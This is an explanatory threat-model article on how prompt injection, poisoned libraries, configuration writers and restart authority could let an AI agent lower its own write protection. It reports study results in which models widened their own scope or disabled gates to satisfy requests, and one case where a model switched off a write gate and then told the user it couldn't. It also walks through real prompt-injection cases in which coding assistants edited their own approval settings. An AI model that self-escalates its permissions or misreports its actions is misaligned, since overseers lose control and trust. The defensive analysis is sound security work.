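# Can a prompt-injected or compromised AI agent lower its own write protection? A threat model for in-process safeguards

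## What is the agent's write protection, and who might try to lower it?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools, which are functions that search a database, edit a file, send a message or run a command. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, treats agents as hybrids of AI models and ordinary software. The ordinary software carries out the model's requests and enforces any limits on them.

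*Write protection* means any rule that limits what the agent may change, including files, database rows, its stored memory and its own configuration. The software keeps a *protection setting*, a value that sets how strict the protection is. This setting can be as small as one variable. For example, the documentation for GitHub's server that connects agents to code repositories lists a variable named GITHUB_READ_ONLY, which controls the server's read-only mode.

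Anyone who can change such a value can lower the protection without having to get past it. In many agents, the value, the check that reads it and the rest of the agent are all part of one running program. So it matters a good deal what the attacker controls in a "compromised" agent.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. A separate program, the *agent loop*, does the running. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With a permission check added, the sequence goes like this:

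1. The loop assembles a text out of its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request.
2. It sends this text to the model.
3. The model replies with a final answer or with a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments.
4. A check compares the tool call with the write protection, and allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
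5. If the answer is yes, the loop runs the tool as ordinary code.
6. The loop appends the result, or the refusal, to the text and goes back to step 2. It stops when the model gives a final answer.

The developer adds step 4. The basic loop in Anthropic's documentation goes straight from the model's request to its execution, and a check can be added in the application's own code. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) write this step out as an algorithm in *Agentao*, an open-source agent runtime. In read-only mode, the algorithm refuses any tool that lacks a read-only flag, before consulting the rules set by the surrounding application. The mode is one field in the runtime's stored state. If that field changes from "read-only" to "full-access", the algorithm can allow tools it would otherwise have refused, even though it is still working correctly.

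An instruction in the prompt ("please stay in this directory") cannot replace step 4, because it only adds to the text that the model reads. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) makes this point and adds that even a check outside the model covers only the paths that lead through it. For example, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits what a command may touch, applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from third-party servers must enforce their own limits. Security researchers have long called the ideal check a reference monitor. Every access must pass through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify.

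Where the check runs matters as much as what it covers. A *process* is a running program and the memory the operating system has given it. The operating system prevents processes from accessing one another's memory unless someone has granted an exception. Within a process, the agent loop, the tools and every library they load can usually read and write the same memory. An *in-process safeguard* is a check that runs in the same process as the agent loop. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts two well-known research defences in this class: CaMeL and Progent, which tests each tool call against a written policy. In *Parallax* (2026), by contrast, the agent process talks to the model but cannot invoke tools. A second process, with its own memory, checks and executes the tool calls.

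The model often runs separately from the agent's tools and in-process checks. Codex, for example, sends web requests to a model on a server, while a process on the user's machine runs the agent loop, the tools and any in-process check.

### A support agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers. The agent can read the order database but may write only to a table of support tickets. Its protection setting is an *environment variable*, a named piece of text that the operating system passes to a program at startup. The variable is called WRITE_MODE and is set to "tickets"; the value "all" would let the agent write to the whole database. At startup, the agent copies the value into a program variable, a named place in its own memory, and from then on it checks only the copy.

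The more specific rules are in a database table. One row allows the agent to change a ticket's status, and another prohibits it from deleting a ticket. Before each tool call, a function in the agent's process reads the program variable and the matching rows, then returns yes or no. A program called a process manager restarts the agent whenever it crashes, and the new process copies WRITE_MODE again.

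This protection depends on a set of components that must all work correctly, which security engineers call the *trusted computing base*. In the support agent, it includes the checking function, the loop, the language interpreter underneath them, every library the agent loads, the database that stores the rules, the process manager, the file that contains WRITE_MODE, and the operating system. Published lists are about as long. *Agent libOS* (2026) includes the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the host operating system, and the human operator when they approve something. In *AGATE*, a gate for tool calls, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) leave most of the surrounding agent software off their list, but concede that the gate still needs that software to intercept calls, deliver genuine approvals and guard the policy files. They also count the defence's own configuration among the assets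 to protect.

Neither the model nor the customers' tickets are on any of these lists. Step 4 would be unnecessary if the design relied on the model to behave correctly.

### Four attackers

The *input-only attacker* controls text that the agent reads, but no code. For the support agent, this is a customer who writes a ticket. The customer uses *prompt injection*, which means placing text in something the agent reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the weakness to the fact that a language model does not inherently separate instructions from data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with real powers whom an outsider can talk into using them.

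In 2025, a team called General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a set-up very similar to the support agent. In Willison's (2025) description, a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions. The assistant is working under a database role that bypasses the rules on who may see which rows. According to *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), published by Supabase, whose database product the team used, the planted text directed the agent to fetch private data and write it into a field that the attacker could read. Nobody lowered a protection setting, because the role already had the access the attack needed.

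How often a model follows hostile instructions depends heavily on how they reach it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark, and 5 to 6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to launch the company's coding agent with a hostile prompt, and the model sent off the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Kim and colleagues would call the exercise direct prompt injection, because the text arrives through the user, and the ticket case indirect. Because the success rates vary so widely, it is prudent to assume that the input-only attacker can eventually obtain any tool call the model can write.

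The *in-process attacker* has code running inside the agent's process or under the same operating-system account. Suppose the support agent uses a library for parsing dates. Someone steals the maintainer's password and publishes a malicious version, which the shop's next update installs. A separate program running under the agent's account also counts, because operating systems normally assign permissions by account. Such a program can usually edit the agent's files and stop its process, and on some systems it can also write to the agent's memory.

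A *configuration attacker* can write the environment variables, settings files or database rows that the safeguard reads. In the shop, this might be a contractor whose database login, issued for a reporting job, can also update the rules table. The contractor could then change the rules without touching the agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a flaw of this kind. It read a project's settings file at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. The file could name commands to run, so a stranger who had written it in a shared repository could run code through it. Anthropic fixed this by not reading project settings until the user has accepted the trust prompt.

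*Restart authority* is the power to stop the agent's process and start it again, possibly with different settings. The shop's on-call engineer has full restart authority. The process manager has part of it, since it restarts the agent after every crash with whatever WRITE_MODE it has on file. A customer whose malformed attachment crashes the agent has even less, because the customer can cause a restart but can't choose the settings the new process will read. If the agent copies its setting only once, at startup, even this limited authority may help an attacker who has already changed the stored value and needs a restart for the change to take effect.

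These are roles, and one person can hold several. All three roles other than the customer come with control of some part of the trusted computing base from the start.

### Two meanings of "compromised"

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tests defences against what it calls a fully compromised model, which obeys the attacker with probability 1, tries every attack in a library, and floods the human approver with requests. The monitor, the policy and the tools' own code stay trustworthy. *AgenticOS* (2026) instead plans for a fully compromised agent *process*, in which the attacker can run arbitrary code.

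In the first sense, the loop's code is intact, but the model's requests serve the attacker. Most threat models for agent defences cover only this case. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) requires protections to survive a compromised model, but gives the attacker no direct access to the host machine. The adversary in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) controls any string the software processes and cannot compromise the host process. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats the tool code as trusted, while allowing for tool outputs that lead the model astray. Agentao does not try to defend against a fully compromised operating-system account. A good result under any of these assumptions is evidence about an attacker who controls only inputs, but provides very little evidence about the stolen library.

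Suppose a ticket tells the support agent to set WRITE_MODE to "all". If the code is intact, the model can request this repeatedly, but a request has an effect only if some tool can write to a place where the protection is stored and the check allows the call. The agent has no tool for changing its own program variables, so this request fails. The rules table is more exposed because the agent does have database tools, and whether it can change the table depends on what the check and the database login permit. If the poisoned date library is running instead, its code can overwrite the program variable or replace the checking function with one that always returns yes. The library does this without a tool call, so step 4 never happens.

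This is why *aiAuthZ* is only half right when it objects that in-process defences work inside "the trust domain the attacker influences through the model". They do share a process with the loop, and they can't stop an attacker who can rewrite the code that checks the model's requests. But they can be sound against an attacker who can only influence what the model requests.

An input-only attacker can easily become an in-process one, though. An agent with a shell tool runs commands the model requests, so the attacker may need only one permitted call. A poisoned model file can put its author in either group. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) points out that the file may contain code that runs when a program loads it, which makes its author an in-process attacker. The file may instead carry a backdoor in the weights, so that a trigger phrase makes the model emit a tool call the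 attacker chose. That call looks the same to the check as one produced by prompt injection, and the same rule can refuse it.

The first kind of compromise doesn't need an attacker either. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) describe an agent whose runtime gives it a tool for editing its own configuration. A user asked it to create a file in the home directory, where it had no permission to write. The agent added the home directory to its own list of writable locations and then created the file. In their later tests, a frontier model with no safeguard saved a change like this on 25 of 72 ordinary requests. Hossain and Mahmud interpret the cases where the user named only a goal as compliance rather than initiative, because the model did what the user wanted and widening its own limits was the shortest way to do it. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of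 the Future* (2026) calls any change an assistant makes to its own permissions or sandbox policy "self-escalation", whatever the motive, and argues that the assistant must never approve such a change itself.

Restart authority can also cause harm without an attacker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that manages servers makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a service when the real fault is in a downstream database. Neither case involves hostile instructions, so a filter that searches incoming text for them would find nothing. The check at step 4 receives the same tool call it would have received from an attacker.

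## How do you work out whether an attacker can reach the setting?

An attacker can change the protection setting indirectly, for example through a ticket that leads the model to edit the rules table. The analysis therefore has to cover both whether the check is sound and which chains of changes can affect the values it reads. Computer scientists developed methods for both in the 1970s, when many users had to share one machine.

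### What the check has to satisfy

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on the same computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed that one of those people was hostile and could write programs. It proposed a defence called the reference monitor, which must be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

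A check is always invoked only if there is no way around it. Anderson argued that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) points out that a check in the agent loop doesn't cover a script the agent writes and runs, so complete coverage becomes an assumption about how the agent is deployed. The assumption holds for the support agent as long as the ticket tool is its only way of writing to the database.

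A check is tamper-proof only if the attacker can't alter it or the values that determine its answers. When the check runs inside the agent's own process, that depends on whether the attacker has code running there too. Anderson made a similar distinction for query systems, programs that only look things up in a database. A check built into such a program could be secure even on the machines of 1972, provided it covered every reference to the data and users couldn't write general programs. The main remaining risk was a trapdoor left by someone who built or maintained the software, so Anderson wanted all of those people to have security clearance, which few organizations could say of the people who maintain their third-party libraries.

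In-process checks look easier to verify than they are. The support agent's checking function may be fifty lines long, but every library in the process can change what those lines do, so a reviewer who wants to rule out tampering has to read the libraries too. Anderson found a similar problem in GCOS III, an operating system for the Honeywell 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off, so the hardware check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

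### A value is as trustworthy as its least trusted writer

The values that the check reads need a rule of their own. Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, supplied one in the mid-1970s. Biba's model gives each program and each piece of data an integrity level, a rank for how far one can trust it. Under its strict policy, a program may not write to data of a higher level or read data of a lower level. For a stored setting, the practical upshot is that the setting is only as trustworthy as the least trusted party that can write it:

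trust(setting) = the minimum of trust(p), over every party p that can change the setting, directly or indirectly.

If an administrator and a contractor can both update the rules table, the shop should trust the table only as much as it trusts the contractor.

In a milder version of the policy, a program may read low-level data but then drops to that level. A support agent that has read a ticket could then write only what the shop would let a customer write. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies a related idea to agents, working out which parties influenced an action and allowing it only if every one of them has the necessary permission. The paper proves that no action escalates privilege with respect to the parties on record, assuming that every action passes through the check and that the record of influences is accurate. The second assumption is hard to meet when a language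 model has just read forty documents.

### The access matrix and the safety question

To apply Biba's rule, one needs to know who can write what. An *access matrix* records this. It has a row for each subject (an active party, such as a user or a process), a column for each object, and the subject's rights in each cell. Part of the shop's matrix might look like this:

| | Ticket table | Rules table | Settings file |
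|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | read | read |
| Contractor | read | read, write | none |
| On-call engineer | read | read | read, write |

The matrix shows the current rights, but it can change because some rights let their holders grant others. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether one can tell in advance where such changes will lead. In their model, a command tests for certain rights and then changes the matrix, for instance by adding a right or creating an object. Their *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that lacked it. They suggest first removing the subjects one trusts not to pass the right on, because otherwise the answer is trivially yes. In the shop, this means removing the administrator, who can edit the rules, but keeping the agent, because its model may follow a stranger's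 instructions.

No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. To prove this, Harrison and colleagues built a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject represents one cell on the tape. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is working there, the machine's current state. The commands update these rights to match the machine's steps and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore predict whether any program will finish, and it is a classic result that no algorithm can do that.

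The result doesn't rule out a proof about a particular design, for example that an agent can never grant itself a right, or algorithms that handle restricted classes of systems. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. Such a command can't both create an object and attach rights to it, which limits the length of the shortest route to a leak, so an algorithm can try everything up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the 1976 argument about how hard this case is and supplied a corrected proof. The class is too narrow to be of much use, because creating a file and making someone its owner takes two changes in an ordinary file system. The question is also decidable if nobody can create anything, because the number of possible matrices is then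 finite, but the search probably takes exponential time.

It is more fruitful to fix the commands in advance. The *take-grant model* does this with a graph whose arrows carry rights. A subject with a "take" right over something can take any right that it holds, and a subject with a "grant" right over something can give it any right of its own. Subjects can also create new points on the graph and delete rights. In an example from Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, subject *a* can grant rights to *c*, and *c* holds a right over *b*. Although *a* has no power to take anything from *c*, it can obtain the right in four steps:

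1. *a* creates a new object *d*, with take and grant rights over it.
2. *a* gives *c* the grant right over *d*.
3. *c* uses this to give *d* its right over *b*.
4. *a* takes the right from *d*.

So rights can flow against the direction of the arrow between *a* and *c* if both cooperate. This makes the safety question much easier, because an algorithm can look for a suitable chain of take and grant arrows instead of simulating sequences of commands. The search takes time proportional to the number of points plus the number of arrows, even if subjects can create unlimited new objects.

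Snyder also analyses theft, in which the original holder of a right never grants it to anyone else but may be tricked into helping in other ways. When an attacker prompt-injects an agent, the attacker never acquires the right to write to the database. The agent keeps that right and uses it as the attacker directs, so it makes sense to trace who can influence an agent as well as how rights are transferred.

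### The support agent as a graph

In a graph of the system, an arrow runs from A to B whenever A can change B, whether or not anyone gave A permission to. If A is a piece of data, the arrow means that a change to A carries over into B. The search starts at the attacker and follows arrows, looking at each only once, until it finds no new points. The points it finds are the attacker's *reach*. The difficulty that Harrison and colleagues found doesn't arise here, because the graph has a fixed set of points and its only rule is that if A can change B and B can change C, then A can change C.

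Suppose the support agent also fetches a courier's tracking page, and the attacker writes that page. As *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) puts the general point, a page's author has authority over the page's content and none over the user's task. Prompt injection creates the arrow from page to tool calls anyway. The starting graph has these arrows:

- page's author → page → tool calls
- tool calls → ticket table → tool calls (the agent also reads tickets)
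- settings file → program variable (at each start)
- agent's program files → checking function (at each start)

The protection fails if the attacker reaches the program variable, the rules table or the checking function. We assume for now that the agent's database login can write orders and tickets but not the rules. Each row after the first adds one facility to the starting graph.

| The agent has | New arrows | The author reaches, besides the page and the tool calls | Remove this arrow to protect the setting |
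|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tool only | none | ticket table | none needed |
| Configuration tool | tool calls → settings file | ticket table, settings file, program variable | tool calls → settings file |
| Shell | tool calls → shell → agent's account; account → settings file, program files, process memory, database login | everything above, plus the checking function and the orders | shell → agent's account |
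| Query tool, with a login that can write the rules | tool calls → database login → orders, rules table | ticket table, orders, rules table | database login → rules table |

With only the ticket tool, the search stops after three steps. The loop back from the ticket table doesn't extend the author's reach, but it lets the author leave instructions in a ticket that the agent will read again after the courier has cleaned up the page. Removing the arrow from tool calls to the ticket table would keep the author out of the database, but the agent would then be unable to do its job.

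The configuration tool edits the file that contains WRITE_MODE, and the new value takes effect when the process manager next restarts the agent. A developer might prefer to keep the tool but have it refuse to change that field. We can test this idea on the graph by giving each field in the settings file its own point. Hossain and Mahmud built a similar safeguard. It refuses changes to the fields that say where the agent may act, even if the owner asks for them in conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger. But the agent may still enable tools, including a shell, which can rewrite the configuration file directly. In the public release, this route becomes available within the same session, without a restart. On the graph, it runs from tool calls to the list of enabled tools, then to the shell, and then to the field that the safeguard was meant to protect.

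*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of individually authorised calls whose combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorise. A check that evaluates each call separately can miss this, so it makes sense to search for paths to the setting in advance.

Once the agent has a shell, blocking the configuration tool doesn't protect the configuration file, because shell commands have all the permissions of the agent's account, including its access to that file. The arrow to the database login is there because the account can read the password. Reading a credential can give the agent the power to change things, much like "take" in Snyder's model. If the shop runs the shell under a separate account with no access to the agent's files, memory or password, it removes all of these paths, and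 the agent can still run commands.

The login also lets the author alter orders without lowering any setting. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action that exceeds the least privilege the user's task requires, and changing an order would count. So it is worth including the data that the setting protects among the targets of the search.

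The last row depends on the tool as well as the login. A ticket tool that accepts only a ticket number, a status and a note gives the model no way to use the login's wider rights, but a query tool lets the model use them because it passes on whatever query the model writes. The check at step 4 of the agent loop may still refuse the query, but its rules come from the table it protects, so a single mistake in how it parses a query could let the attacker rewrite the rest of the rules. If the administrator revokes the login's right to write to that table, the database server will refuse the change even if the check allows it. The orders would still be reachable on the graph, with only the check protecting them.

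You can also run the same search backwards, starting from the protection and following the arrows in reverse, to find the parties over whom Biba's rule takes its minimum. For the program variable, they include the engineer who edits the settings file. For the checking function, they include the maintainer of the date library, even in the first row of the table, where the page's author cannot harm the setting.

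### Where the graph misleads

The calculation treats every possible change as certain, so it overstates the attacker's reach wherever an arrow has a filter. The clearest case is the arrow from page to tool calls, where even Anthropic's success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts is treated as certain success. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same worst-case assumption in a formal model, where the agent makes the injected call whenever there is one. The assumption is reasonable when an attacker can easily make many attempts. At 0.1% each, a thousand independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

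Some filters, such as database permissions, are stricter than that and give the same result every time. An arrow that the database server always blocks should be removed from the graph. But any filter used to justify removing an arrow should be added to the trusted computing base, because the conclusion about whether an attacker can reach the setting now depends on it.

Cutting every doubtful arrow can prevent an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. Hempel and colleagues tested a strict version of their monitor, which blocked every effect that its policy could not confirm as acceptable. With this version, the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark. When a language model judged the doubtful cases instead, the agent completed 85.1%, and the difference in successful attacks was within the noise.

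A missing arrow is more dangerous, because the search then misses a real path and the system looks safe when it isn't. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent setting up a code repository follows an outsider's guide and writes a pre-commit hook, a small script that runs automatically whenever someone records a change. A diagram that treated the repository as plain data would have no arrow from its files to running commands. Even an automated search depends on the model being complete. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an evaluator that exhaustively explores a model of a defence up to a set bound, but someone has to specify the model first, and finding the paths it omits requires tests on the real system.

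People are also easy to leave out of the graph. The shop's on-call engineer reads tickets and can edit the settings file. If the engineer reads in a ticket that the courier integration will fail until WRITE_MODE is "all", believes it and makes the change, the page's author has reached the setting using only the ticket tool. The entry in the table's first row is "none needed" only because the graph has no arrow from the ticket table to the engineer.

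## Can prompt injection alone lower the protection?

Prompt injection alone can lower the protection only if the model can call a tool that writes the protection setting or something the setting depends on. Apart from deceiving people who read a hostile ticket, an attacker who controls only the model's input can act only through the model's tool calls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". If no available tool call can change the setting, directly or indirectly, the protection holds even when the model obeys the attacker completely.

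### Three versions of the support agent

If a customer's ticket instructs the agent that has only the ticket tool to set WRITE_MODE to "all", the model cannot do this, however many times it tries. It can call a tool named set_write_mode, but the loop has no function of that name and returns an error. It can write "WRITE_MODE=all" in a ticket's note, but the database stores this as text, and nothing in the shop reads notes as settings.

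This relies on the ticket tool's code being sound. If the code builds each database query by pasting the note into the query's text, a specially written note could become part of the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, would let the agent run queries that nobody meant it to run. The usual fix is to send the query and the values to the database separately. So a developer's claim that no tool writes the setting has to cover everything the tools can do, which may be more than their descriptions mention.

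In the second version, the shop adds the configuration tool so that staff can tell the agent to change its opening hours or the language of its replies. Those settings are in the same file as WRITE_MODE, so the ticket can now succeed with one call unless someone has written a rule against it.

In the third version, a developer has made the tool refuse any change to WRITE_MODE. The file also has a field called PROFILE, which selects a group of values to load at startup. One profile, written for the yearly stock count, overrides WRITE_MODE with "all". The tool still accepts changes to PROFILE, so the attacker can lower the protection by selecting that profile, without changing WRITE_MODE directly. Fields like this are easy to miss because they look like preferences. Changing the location of the settings file can have the same effect, and so can a permissive default that applies when a value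 is missing.

### An agent that can edit its own configuration

The agent that gave itself access to the home directory ran on software that provides every agent with a configuration tool, even those without file or shell access. *What May an Agent Change About Itself?* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026), the current version of their study, measures how often models use this tool to widen their own limits and compares ways to stop them.

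A single file holds the agent's configuration. One tool lists the fields that the agent may set, and another changes a field without asking the user to confirm. Hossain and Mahmud kept these tools because they found that agents perform worse when they can't name a setting they are missing. They sort the fields into three classes:

- *Capability* fields determine what the agent can do, for example which tools it has. The agent may change these when asked.
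- *Scope* fields determine where it may act and who may reach it.
- *Gate* fields control the mechanism that enforces the limits. Changing one gives the agent no new ability, but it removes a check on the abilities it has.

Under their rule, the agent may not change its scope or loosen its gates. In the support agent, WRITE_MODE would be a scope field and the rules table would be a gate.

The rule protects six fields. For each one, the study includes an *indirect* request, where the user asks for an outcome and changing the field is the shortest way to get it, and a *direct* request, which names the change. The last column below shows how often the main model saved a protected value across both kinds of request when nothing stopped it.

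| Protected field | Class | What the user wants in the indirect request | Saved, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directories the agent may write to | scope | a file in the home directory | 1 |
| Who may send it messages | scope | a named colleague able to message it | 0 |
| Network address it listens on | scope | access from a laptop on the same wifi | 10 |
| Variable that holds its access token | scope | use of the variable a secrets manager exports | 4 |
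| Commands it may not run | gate | no more messages that something is denied | 4 |
| Whether it may write after reading untrusted content | gate | notes saved after it has read a web page | 6 |

Six more requests, bringing the total to eighteen, are controls that ask for legitimate capability changes and should succeed. Every request includes permission for the agent to change its settings. In pilot runs without that permission, the main model changed nothing because of an instruction in the tool's description not to configure things on its own initiative.

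The main model was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna with reasoning switched off. It received most requests six times, in two runs of three passes. A small open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, received each request once. Hossain and Mahmud compared six conditions. The first had no defence. The next three added a prohibition to the agent's instructions. One listed the six field names, one described the six forbidden effects without naming fields, and one did both. In the last two, the configuration tool itself refused the protected changes. One used neutral tool descriptions, and the other used the product's real ones, which name the protected fields.

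These are the main model's results. An attempt means that the model called the tool to make a protected change, whether or not the tool saved the change.

| Defence | Saved, indirect requests | Saved, direct requests | Attempts, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 25 |
| Prompt naming the fields | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 10 |
| Prompt naming the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 | 19 |
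| Prompt naming both (one run) | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 4 |
| Check in the tool, neutral descriptions | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 26 |
| Check in the tool, real descriptions | 0 of 35 | 0 of 36 | 25 |

With no defence, the model saved a protected value on 25 of 72 requests. In five of six passes of the wifi request, it opened the agent's interface to the whole local network, although the user never mentioned the network address. The home-directory incident did not recur, and the main model never saved a protected value in response to the request for a file. The small model saved protected values on 7 of 12 requests.

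All of these requests came from the user, so the study doesn't directly measure prompt injection. In a separate test with six hostile web pages, the models never attempted a write, so the write gate went untested. The 25 of 72 is better read as how often a model makes the change once it accepts the request as legitimate. In a prompt injection attack, the model would first have to accept the injected instruction as legitimate.

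### Prohibitions in the prompt and checks in the tool

The two single prompts failed in opposite ways. When the prompt listed the field names, the model refused every request that used those names but still made the same changes for users who only described a goal. For example, it moved the access token to a different variable in all six passes of the secrets-manager request, even though the prompt listed that field as forbidden. When the prompt described effects instead, the model refused the requests that only described a goal but complied with about half of those that named a field.

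Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares the prohibition with the words of the request and gives too little weight to what its own call will do. They infer this from the results and did not examine the model's internal workings, but the pattern is large and appeared in both runs. Combining the two texts reduced saved changes from 12 of 36 with no defence to 4 of 36 in the same run. In one of those four cases, the model switched off the write gate and then told the user that it couldn't, so a user who relied on that reply would have thought the protection was still in place.

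The users in this study got past the prohibitions by accident, through the way they happened to phrase a request. An attacker can choose the phrasing deliberately and try several versions, so a prompt prohibition is weaker against prompt injection than these figures suggest.

A check in the tool avoids the problem because it examines the field and value in the call, regardless of the conversation that led to it. Across both models and both versions of the check, the models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases, and the tool saved none of them. The code guarantees this result because the tool never saves a change that it refuses.

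The check still has to detect a protected change in every form it can take. Some fields accept a structured value, which can contain a protected field. The check therefore searches the whole value, ignoring case, for the two fields that can be hidden this way. A second list names every field the agent may set, so the agent can't set a new field until a developer adds it to that list. A developer could add a new scope field and forget to protect it. Hossain and Mahmud propose deriving both lists from a single record of each field's class, but they have not yet built this.

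They also looked for ways round their own check. They first sent seventeen candidate changes directly to the tool, without a model. The tool refused nine, and of the eight it saved, only those that enabled a shell opened a way to widen the agent's limits. They then gave the main model seventeen requests designed to find gaps, including some in which the user rejects the first refusal and insists on the outcome. The model saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases with no defence. With the check in place, it attempted a protected change in 33 of 98 cases and saved none. However, it enabled the shell when a user told it to stop reporting that things were denied.

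Legitimate changes succeeded about as often with the check (22 of 35 and 20 of 32 cases) as without it (21 of 36). But this comparison could easily miss a small drop in success, because many of the failures happened when the model misunderstood the configuration format.

The rates are rough. The study covers two models and one agent, which had no shell during the tests. It uses only six wordings for each type of request, and Hossain and Mahmud put the effective sample closer to 6 than to 36 because repeated passes of one wording tend to agree. Another model might save far more or far fewer protected values when nothing stops it. This uncertainty matters little for the zero result, which depends on whether the check recognises the change.

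### Why the check refuses the owner too

The check rejects a scope change even when the agent's real owner asks for it in conversation, because the tool receives only the call, with no record of whose message led to it. An owner who wants the change has to edit the file directly, through a channel that establishes who is making the edit.

The clearest example is the field that lists who may message the agent. If the agent could change this field in conversation, a stranger could send a message persuading the agent to add them to the list, and no later check would stop it.

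Marking the messages that the owner types, as Joshi's software does, doesn't fully solve this problem. The mark is useful evidence of who typed a message, but it doesn't establish what caused a particular tool call. Suppose the shop's owner asks the support agent to summarise today's tickets, and a customer's ticket says to change WRITE_MODE. If the agent then makes the change, the customer's ticket caused that call, even though the owner's message was genuine.

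The tool could instead ask the owner to confirm each protected change in a separate window. That would establish who approved the change, but the protection would depend on the owner reading the request. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and gave each one less attention as the number grew. Most of those prompts were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often people approve a hostile change. A confirmation required only for the six protected fields would also appear less often, and people might read it more carefully. But a prompt-injected agent could still change a protected setting if the owner approved its request.

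Hossain and Mahmud found a related problem in modes that an agent can leave on its own. Their software can start an agent in a read-only phase with five reading tools and an exit tool that moves it to a phase where it may write. On 24 tasks whose correct first step was to read something or do nothing, the main model scored 91.7% with the exit tool and 100% without it. Its mistakes were unnecessary attempts to change phase. The sample is tiny, and without the exit tool the agent can't do any task that requires writing. But any tool that lets an agent leave read-only mode also lets it change its own protection setting. A person or a separate program could make the switch instead.

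### Coding assistants that could change their own approvals

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found a write path of this kind in several commercial coding assistants. These assistants are built to edit files, and they often keep their own settings in files within the same project.

GitHub's Copilot was the clearest case. It could change project files without the user's approval, including the settings file to which Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* traces the flaw. Willison's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (2025) describes how a prompt injection could direct Copilot to edit its settings so that it would stop asking the user to approve later operations. That made it possible to run commands on the user's machine. In MITRE's public catalogue entry for the flaw, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists Visual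 Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12.

The code editor Cursor had a flaw involving the file that lists its MCP servers, which are programs that supply an agent with extra tools. Cursor starts the programs on the list, and according to SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*, it didn't require approval when its agent created the file. The Aim Labs researchers who found the flaw reported that suggested edits reached the disk and took effect before the user could accept or reject them. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3. Hossain and Mahmud would class a list of tools as a capability field, which an agent may change. But they count a capability as scope if it gives the agent another way to change its limits, and a list of programs to run clearly does.

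Claude Code's sandbox made one settings file read-only but left a second one unprotected if it did not exist when the program started. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add commands to it, which would run outside the sandbox at the next restart. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) dates the disclosure to 6 February 2026 and rates the severity at 7.7. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. Text alone isn't enough for this attack, because it needs code running in the sandbox, but running code there is part of a coding agent's job. Developers can make the same mistake if they protect only the files that already exist on the disk.

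All three vendors have fixed these flaws, so they remain only in old versions. According to Willison, by September 2025 sensibly designed agents already restricted their own ability to change their settings.

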